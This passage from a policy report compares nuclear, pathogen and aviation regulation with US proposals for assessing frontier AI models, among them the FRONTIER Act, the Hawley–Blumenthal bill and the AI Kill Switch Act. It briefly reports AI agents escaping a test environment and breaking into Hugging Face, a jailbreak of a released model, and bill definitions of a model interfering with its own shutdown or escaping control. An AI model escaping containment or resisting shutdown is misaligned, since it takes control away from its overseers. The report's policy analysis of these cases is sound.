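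The NRC keeps inspecting after it grants the licence. At least two resident inspectors work full time at every plant. The NRC says they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch staff work the equipment. The AEC began a trial of such inspectors in June 1974, and the NRC assigned 20 to plants in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

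At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979 after small equipment failures that the operators misread. The NRC then paid much more attention to operators' training and each plant's history. In OpenAI's test escapes in 2026, staff similarly misjudged alerts from monitoring tools. Someone who reads the log every morning might catch that kind of failure, which a design review can't. METR's staff at Anthropic come closest to this role in AI, although they are there at the company's invitation.

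The industry pays for most of this. Under the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget in fees. Companies pay $337 an hour for the NRC's work on their own applications and inspections, so a review that took 10,000 staff hours would cost about $3.4 million. These hourly charges bring in $188.2 million. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees, which licence holders owe whether or not the NRC approves anything new.

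An AI assessor could use the same split. The $84 million that the Institute for Progress thought CAISI needed would come to about $17 million each for the five American developers with testing agreements. An annual fee would work better than a charge per test, because the assessor's income wouldn't depend on how many models companies submitted. The fee would also have to be compulsory, or a company could punish the assessor for a harsh report by withholding payment.

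### Did the NRC hold the industry back?

The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, complains that only two reactors started operating in nearly 40 years under the NRC's previous licensing process. Fletcher (2026) says in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* that reviews could take five years.

The two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are a weak example of slow licensing. They received their licences in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, so construction took much longer than a five-year review. In 2017 utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors that the NRC had already licensed. Safety rules can also raise construction costs, so the NRC may deserve some of the blame, but the number of finished reactors doesn't show how much.

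In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The NRC has since capped what applicants pay for many reviews, so a late review costs the agency money. It has also limited its expert advisory committee's work to new and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Under a rule from October, the NRC aims to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months (Newsroom America).

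Even a six-month appeal would be too slow for a company in Anthropic's position in June 2026, when the government kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. An AI appeals body would need the power to suspend an order within days while it heard the full case.

The NRC is also inspecting less. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the cut in routine inspection hours at 38%, though each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The agency points to improved performance since 2000 and to inspections that rarely find anything. With 25 years of records, this is a reasonable way to set priorities, unless the inspections themselves kept plants careful. AI assessors have no such records, so they would be guessing which checks to drop.

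The change to security drills, in which a mock attack force tries to get past a plant's guards, is more questionable. The NRC will stop leading the drills by 2028 and will watch plant owners run them instead, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An owner has little reason to hire the attackers most likely to embarrass it. If CAISI did the same with Heron, the developer would choose the jailbreakers and CAISI would only observe.

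The overhaul also blurs the line Congress drew in 1974 between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. Forty years later, the NRC (2014) still credited the separation of "the regulator from the promoter" with making nuclear oversight credible. But according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, Trump ordered the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In June 2025 he also dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. Faster decisions can still be sound, and in September 2026 a House committee unanimously backed six bills on nuclear regulation. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, argues that such reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence. A president could likewise weaken an AI assessor's independence, even if a statute established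 it.

### A list of pathogens and a definition of experiments

The US select agent programme controls a published list of pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Congress greatly strengthened the programme in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. A laboratory that wants to keep anything on the list must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

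The programme denied 18 people access in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program). Inspectors who find a serious problem tell the laboratory at once, without waiting for the report.

This works well for possession, because a laboratory manager can check a vial's label against the list, but badly for experiments that create something new. In 2011 two research groups created strains of H5N1 bird flu that nobody could have listed in advance, altering the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

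The government tried to define such research in policies issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) warned that focusing on pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could miss some dangerous work. A virus that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still cause a pandemic if it infects enough people.

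A new policy replaced these in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets both parts of the definition:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment.
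- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

Suppose a professor wants federal money to study which mutations would let a bird virus infect pigs. The professor must first judge whether the work might meet the definition. If it might, a university panel of at least five people helps weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single independent body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. If the professor declares that the definition doesn't apply, the independent body may audit that declaration, but it can audit at most a quarter of them each year. If the declaration is false, the professor and the university can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

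*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), calls the earlier policies "multiple, complex and subjective" and the new one clear. A single policy is certainly simpler, but the definition is still subjective, because it covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and two virologists could easily disagree about which outcomes qualify.

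AI regulators face the same choice. The EU's computing-power threshold, like the pathogen list, is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A threshold based on what a model could do to a hospital's network would be closer to the concern but harder to apply consistently. The pathogen programme uses both approaches, because the new policy leaves the select agent rules in place. An AI regime could likewise use computing power to decide which developers must register and capability tests to decide which models need precautions.

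The pathogen case also shows that stopping work before there is a way to approve it can cause long delays. Federal agencies began suspending potentially dangerous projects in May 2025. More than a year later, in July 2026, the projects were still on hold and would stay so until the agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), some infectious disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This is similar to the argument that withholding AI models hurts defenders.

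Private research is the largest gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that, apart from the select agent rules, federal policy generally doesn't cover it. The new policy asks institutions without federal money to comply voluntarily, and its drafters acknowledge that a full ban would need a statute. Attaching conditions to grants would be even less effective for AI, since private companies fund nearly all frontier models.

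### Boeing's staff as the government's checkers

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. With Congress's approval, it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these authorised representatives, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's standards. Much of the work is routine, such as confirming that a seat passed its fire test.

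The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest congressional account. The committee's majority staff found serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA, including pressure on Boeing's employees to keep to the production schedule. Boeing also withheld important information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while federal guidelines assumed a response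 within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required Boeing to share this test result.

The committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorised representatives. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA. This failure is the one most specific to delegation, because a representative who reports a fault to the regulator has to bypass the manager who sets their pay. Government engineers can also miss faults, but they can report the ones they find without that conflict.

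The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. More government inspectors wouldn't have been enough to fix that, because they would have applied the same assumption about how pilots react. AI testers could make a similar mistake if they checked that Heron refused every request on an official list but not whether the list resembled what attackers do.

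In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed the conditions. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can take control without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each employee who acts for it, and those employees can talk to it directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined.

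The reforms helped, but didn't remove the conflict. An expert review required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence the representatives' pay and their ranking if the company put staff on unpaid leave. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. This was an assembly fault, so better design certification wouldn't have prevented it.

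AI developers already do most of the testing of their own models, and a government could make some of that testing official by delegating it. The aviation record suggests that the government should delegate routine checks, test for new or poorly understood dangers itself, and give the company's testers a protected way to reach an official. When OpenAI's monitors flagged its agents in June, a duty to report the alert might have brought in someone with less stake in finishing the test.

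### How far the comparisons hold

Each regime depends on facts about its subject that may not be true of AI models. The four most important are whether inspectors can count the objects, whether there is a stable way to measure the danger, how fast products change, and how much the government knows independently.

Reactors and airliners are easy to count. The United States has 94 commercial reactors at 54 plants, Fletcher reports, so placing two resident inspectors at each plant takes at least 108 people. Airliners have serial numbers. Pathogens are harder to count because a few cells can become billions overnight, so the select agent programme concentrates on buildings and people. Model weights are also hard to count once published. After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, nobody could say how many copies existed. Before release, however, a handful of companies hold the most capable models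 in large data centres, which inspectors could visit.

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, disputed the most popular of these comparisons, the one with nuclear governance, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Open-weight models are hard to count, which is a good reason to agree with them about those models. The argument is less persuasive for closed models still in training, because there are fewer training sites to inspect than nuclear plants.

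Engineers can express the danger of a reactor or an aircraft as a probability. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year, which would mean about one such accident a century across the 94 US reactors. The FAA's guidance for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is roughly one in a billion flight hours. These figures depend on assumptions, as the 737 MAX showed, but the units stay the same from one decade to the next. AI testers have only success rates on cyber ranges, which soon become too easy for newer models.

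*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raises a deeper objection, that harm depends on who is using a model and for what. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketing department or a fraudster will send it. The objection is right about fraud and about requests to find a flaw in code, but it is less convincing when a model can take over a hardened network unaided, because the model has that ability whoever uses it. The select agent programme handles a similar problem by asking who wants the pathogen and where they will keep it, as officials now do with trusted partners.

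AISI can cheaply let a model attack a simulated company and watch whether it succeeds, whereas nobody can melt down a reactor as a test. This is a large advantage for AI assessors, who can therefore rely less on a developer's calculations than nuclear regulators have to.

Trump's order allows 18 months for a reactor decision. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Castro's comparison with the FAA's reviews of new aircraft is a fair reason not to copy these timetables. But aircraft also change in small steps. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of a design from the 1960s, and in 2016 it made MCAS much more powerful without key FAA staff understanding the change. AI companies update models far more often, so an assessor needs a rule for deciding which updates require a new test, and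 shouldn't rely on a company's description of an update as minor.

**Expertise.** The US government built the first reactors and still runs nuclear laboratories, and its scientists handle dangerous pathogens. It also tests some reactors before the NRC reviews them. Under an October 2026 rule, companies can use results from Energy and War Department demonstration reactors in their applications, but the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial design, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The FAA depends more on aircraft manufacturers for expertise, so it delegates checks to them.

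Governments don't build frontier models, and CAISI's regular budget is about a hundredth of the NRC's. But the NSA and GCHQ know more about breaking into networks than most AI companies do. The October rule is a precedent for letting a civilian assessor use the NSA's classified results while making the decision itself.

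## Proposals for a permanent US assessor

No American statute yet gives an agency the job of assessing frontier models. CAISI rests on decisions by commerce secretaries, and the NSA's role rests on an executive order that the next president could revoke. Members of Congress, think tanks and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed more lasting arrangements. They disagree about who should test, who should decide, and whether anyone in government needs to see a model before its release.

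### Three bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Two House bills followed in July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act*, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

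| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | Energy Department | The developer, checked by a licensed private verifier | Nobody before an incident |
| Setting the threshold | Congress, by computing power | Congress, by computing power and company size; developers set their own risk thresholds under Commerce rules | Congress, with yearly updates by CISA |
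| Checking safeguards and company security | Energy Department, mainly for safeguards | Private verifier | CISA, for the ability to shut a model down |
| Deciding on release | The developer, if it takes part in testing | The developer; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The developer; Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident |
| Enforcing decisions and hearing appeals | Fines of at least $1 million a day; no appeal clause | Commerce hearing, then federal court | Petition to Homeland Security, then federal appeals court |
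| What triggers review | Training with more than 10^26 calculations | A report at least every six months; an "imminent catastrophic risk" for an emergency order | An incident |
| Time limit | None for a test; the programme ends after seven years | 45 days for a first order, then 90 days at a time | None for an order |

None of the three is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the Senate bill by June 2026 beyond its referral to committee. Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, dates from 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse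 and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a plan that only Democrats support has little chance before 2029.

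### Testing at the Energy Department

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests, including jailbreak attempts by teams as skilled as serious attackers. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused couldn't release its model, and publishing the weights would count as a release.

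The bill's threshold, 10^26 calculations, is ten times the EU's. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days would take about 290 days to reach this one. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, so the bill wouldn't affect a small start-up training its own model today.

The bill requires developers to take part in testing, but it doesn't require their models to pass. Even if Heron took over every simulated network the department built, its developer could still release it as long as the developer had cooperated. The bill's weakness is that it sets no deadline for finishing the tests. Officials who disliked the results could keep asking for more material, and the developer would risk penalties of $1 million a day if it launched before they were satisfied. The developer could sue under general administrative law, but the bill offers no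 quick appeal. A fixed testing period, like the 30 days in Trump's order, would remove most of this problem.

Hawley and Blumenthal intended the programme mainly to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. Gathering evidence first is sensible when nobody has run such a regime before. But the harms to be studied range from loss of control to damage to "healthy labor markets", and testing a model cannot measure its effect on labor markets.

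### Private verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to independent verification organisations, private firms licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these firms. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.

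A verifier would have access to a company's systems, staff and unredacted records, and would examine models that the company uses only internally. It would send its reports to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't edit them first. Developers would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours. These duties would have covered OpenAI's research prototype, which a review before release would have missed.

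Verifiers would have a stronger legal position than METR has at Anthropic, but developers would still choose and pay them. Commerce would write rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be dangerous. The bill would not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. It would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing their licence would be their main incentive to be rigorous.

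The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written by Rep. Lori Trahan's office for an earlier draft, defends private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, similarly argues that licensing verifiers is more flexible than writing technical standards into law. CAISI's trouble keeping directors and finding money makes this plausible. But Commerce would have to judge whether each verifier's methods work, so it would still need its own experts.

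Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which isn't really a technical question. The bill calls a developer's precautions acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Engineers can estimate how Heron might attack a hospital, but elected officials should decide whether its value to medical research justifies that risk. The bill gives much of that decision to a private firm.

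Another flaw, which is easier to fix, is that the under secretary could raise the computing-power threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use. Suppose the secretary orders Heron offline on 1 November, ten days after its launch. The order must describe what creates the danger and what would end the suspension. If there was no time to warn the company, the secretary must explain why in writing. If the company requests a hearing on 2 November, Commerce has until 2 December to decide and must show that the evidence supports the order. The suspension then lapses on 9 December unless the secretary issues a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on new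 findings.

This is much better than the letter Anthropic received in June, which gave no reasons and had no end date. But no court could review Heron's first order until a final one replaced it, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic's entire 18-day shutdown would have fitted into that period. If the secretary let the first order lapse, a court might never examine the evidence. Congress could fix this by letting a judge suspend a first order within days.

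The bill would also make these orders the only way for anyone in government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an is-informed letter for that purpose, but it could still send one that gave a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same without mentioning a catastrophe.

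### Shutdown after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps through CISA after an incident. Incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, escaping control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer didn't intend. A jailbreak by itself wouldn't count, so the department couldn't have used this power against Fable 5 in June.

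A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to reply. If it didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a final order. This would be a faster route to a judge than under the FRONTIER Act, but a shutdown order under Lieu's bill would have no expiry date, so a company that lost in court could stay shut down indefinitely.

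Lieu's bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain the gap. Officials could argue that the break-in is still covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled. A company's lawyers would answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act because of the break-in, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes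 for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

### A statute for CAISI

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which would have written CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft took this provision from an older bipartisan bill. CAISI would have overseen evaluations of American and foreign systems, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would also have certified the private verifiers. Developers would still have decided whether to release their systems. The final FRONTIER Act makes the new under secretary responsible for the licensing and doesn't mention CAISI, so CAISI's legal future depends on other bills, such as the one the House Science Committee approved in June.

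A statute like the June draft would make the centre harder to close, but the commerce secretary would still appoint its director. The statute wouldn't have prevented the removal of Collin Burns after four days. To prevent a removal like that, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and list the grounds for dismissal.

### Proposals that need less new law

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) would keep Executive Order 14409 and add a check on the NSA. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluations. These nonprofit laboratories work almost entirely for the government, so they don't depend on developers for money.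 NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The NSA would still set the threshold, and agencies would still make the final designation. The developer would decide on release, the review would still last up to 30 days, and there would be no new appeal. The plan is attractive because officials could start without waiting for Congress, at centres that already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Liu acknowledges that the added check would take time. It would also be less independent of the NSA than of the companies. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres Liu suggests, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Livermore or Los Alamos, which are the same type of research centre but work for the Energy Department,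 would have less reason to please the NSA.

The Center for American Progress focuses more on the decision to restrict a model than on testing. It thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Any restriction would require disclosure and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The proposal doesn't name a testing agency or set a maximum length for a restriction. Its best feature is that the protections would apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close the FRONTIER Act's gap for export controls. They would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

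Dario Amodei's June proposal goes furthest towards approval before release. Third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block a dangerous model. The proposal promises protection against political favouritism, but its effectiveness would depend on the deadline for a decision and how quickly a company could appeal. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could afford mandatory tests more easily than a smaller rival, which is a reason to look closely at the details. However, Anthropic had also just become the company most exposed to a government that blocks models with no rules for doing so.

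*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a similar proposal that Senate negotiators were drafting in September. The draft combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state laws. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.

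### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As a White House task force, it can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but it can't impose a duty on a company unless an existing law allows it. It also might not outlast this president. Its most important effect may be to give intelligence officials more influence. The NSA director already sets the threshold for covered models, and the task force puts another intelligence official at the centre of AI policy.

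That month, Senators Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Clayton and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter as a request for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. The letter does not create an assessor, but it is a sign that some Republicans also want more than the current arrangement. Cantwell separately set out six principles for legislation on 7 October, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) identifies federal testing as a central part of them.

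### What the states already require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois legislators have passed a bill that adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

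None of these laws requires a government laboratory to test a model or an official to approve its release. Developers evaluate their own models and set their own thresholds, and the state's main role is to make them do so publicly.

Congress can displace state laws like these, but a president generally can't by executive order alone. The June draft would have displaced them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which has no end date, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

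California would lose less than this suggests, because the bill borrows the state's definition of catastrophic risk and many of its duties. The timing is a bigger problem, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and Commerce would have six months to set up a channel for incident reports. California could argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force. If that argument failed, oversight would be weaker than it is now for months. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

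Supporters of a single standard worry about companies having to satisfy fifty states. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies. The FRONTIER Act meets the request for audits but only part of the request for standards, because each developer would still write its own framework within Commerce's minimum rules.

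### Which agency should lead

CAISI has the most testing experience of the civilian candidates, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The FRONTIER Act would give the same department the power to issue emergency orders. The commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security before issuing one, but could ignore the advice.

The NSA knows the most about foreign hackers, but it wants to use the models itself, so it is better suited to advising on assessments than to leading them.

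The Energy Department's laboratories have advantages that the other candidates lack, including supercomputers, guarded sites and thousands of scientists with security clearances. They could hold a model's weights more safely than most offices, and the department's nuclear security agency has already worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's models reveal weapons knowledge. But much of the laboratories' experience is in physics and nuclear weapons, and the department would be assessing companies that it works with on using AI for science. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict of interest, because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

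CISA, which Lieu's bill would put in charge of shutdowns, knows the hospitals and utilities that an attack would hit but has much less experience testing models.

A new independent regulator would neither sell models nor use them for spying, and could combine technical staff with legal powers. It would also take the longest to build, because Congress would have to create it and it would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. None of the three bills would create one. Its independence might not last, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president.

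Congress could divide the work among several agencies. CAISI could run the ordinary tests and publish the methods, the Department of Energy laboratories could host the most sensitive models, and the NSA could supply classified advice. Deciding whether to block a model is the hardest job to assign, and the best reason to create a new body.

### Objections to a mandatory regime

The usual complaint that testing delays launches applies more to some of these proposals than to others. Neither House bill makes a company wait for a test before a launch. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could, because it has no deadline, and so could the Senate draft or Amodei's plan. A short deadline, with release allowed by default once it passes, as in encryption reviews, would address much of the complaint. It would help less if a company's competitors abroad don't have to wait at all.

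Critics also fear that compulsory checks will protect the biggest companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. The FRONTIER Act's size limits are meant to prevent this. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says they would let "smaller innovators" avoid federal red tape. That seems right for verification, which would start only at $10 billion in spending. But the bill counts the computing used to train the original model as well as to make any later changes, so a small company that retrains a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer and owe public reports. Some large companies are also dissatisfied. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing duties in the June draft.

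**Free speech.** American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it is published. The free-speech objection is strongest for open-weight models, because posting weights online resembles posting encryption source code, the subject of the withdrawn 1999 ruling. Suspending a closed model looks more like stopping a service, although its users could argue that they have a right to the information it provides.

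Defenders of regulation can reply that the government is controlling what software does, not the ideas it expresses. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that encryption source code is protected speech, but that the government has more room to regulate it because it also performs a function. A rule based on whether Heron can break into a network fits that reasoning well, unlike a rule against models whose output favors certain political opinions.

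Even a justified restraint needs a fair procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove their case. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, the most vulnerable part of the FRONTIER Act would be the weeks it allows without court review. A restraint may also stop working before the courts finish reviewing it. In 1979 a judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case about six months later after a newspaper published similar material. An order against an open-weight model would probably fail in the same way once people had downloaded the model.

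**Delegated power.** When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This is a low bar, and the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal statute for failing it since 1935. The FRONTIER Act's figures for deaths and damage give the secretary fairly clear guidance, though its instruction to weigh benefits against risks is looser. A related rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. It poses a greater legal risk to what Commerce did in June under a law written for other purposes than to a new statute that explicitly grants the power.

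Private verifiers also raise a legal problem, because courts dislike private bodies exercising government power. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having verifiers report and recommend while the secretary decides. A law that let a verifier block a release by itself would be much harder to defend in court.
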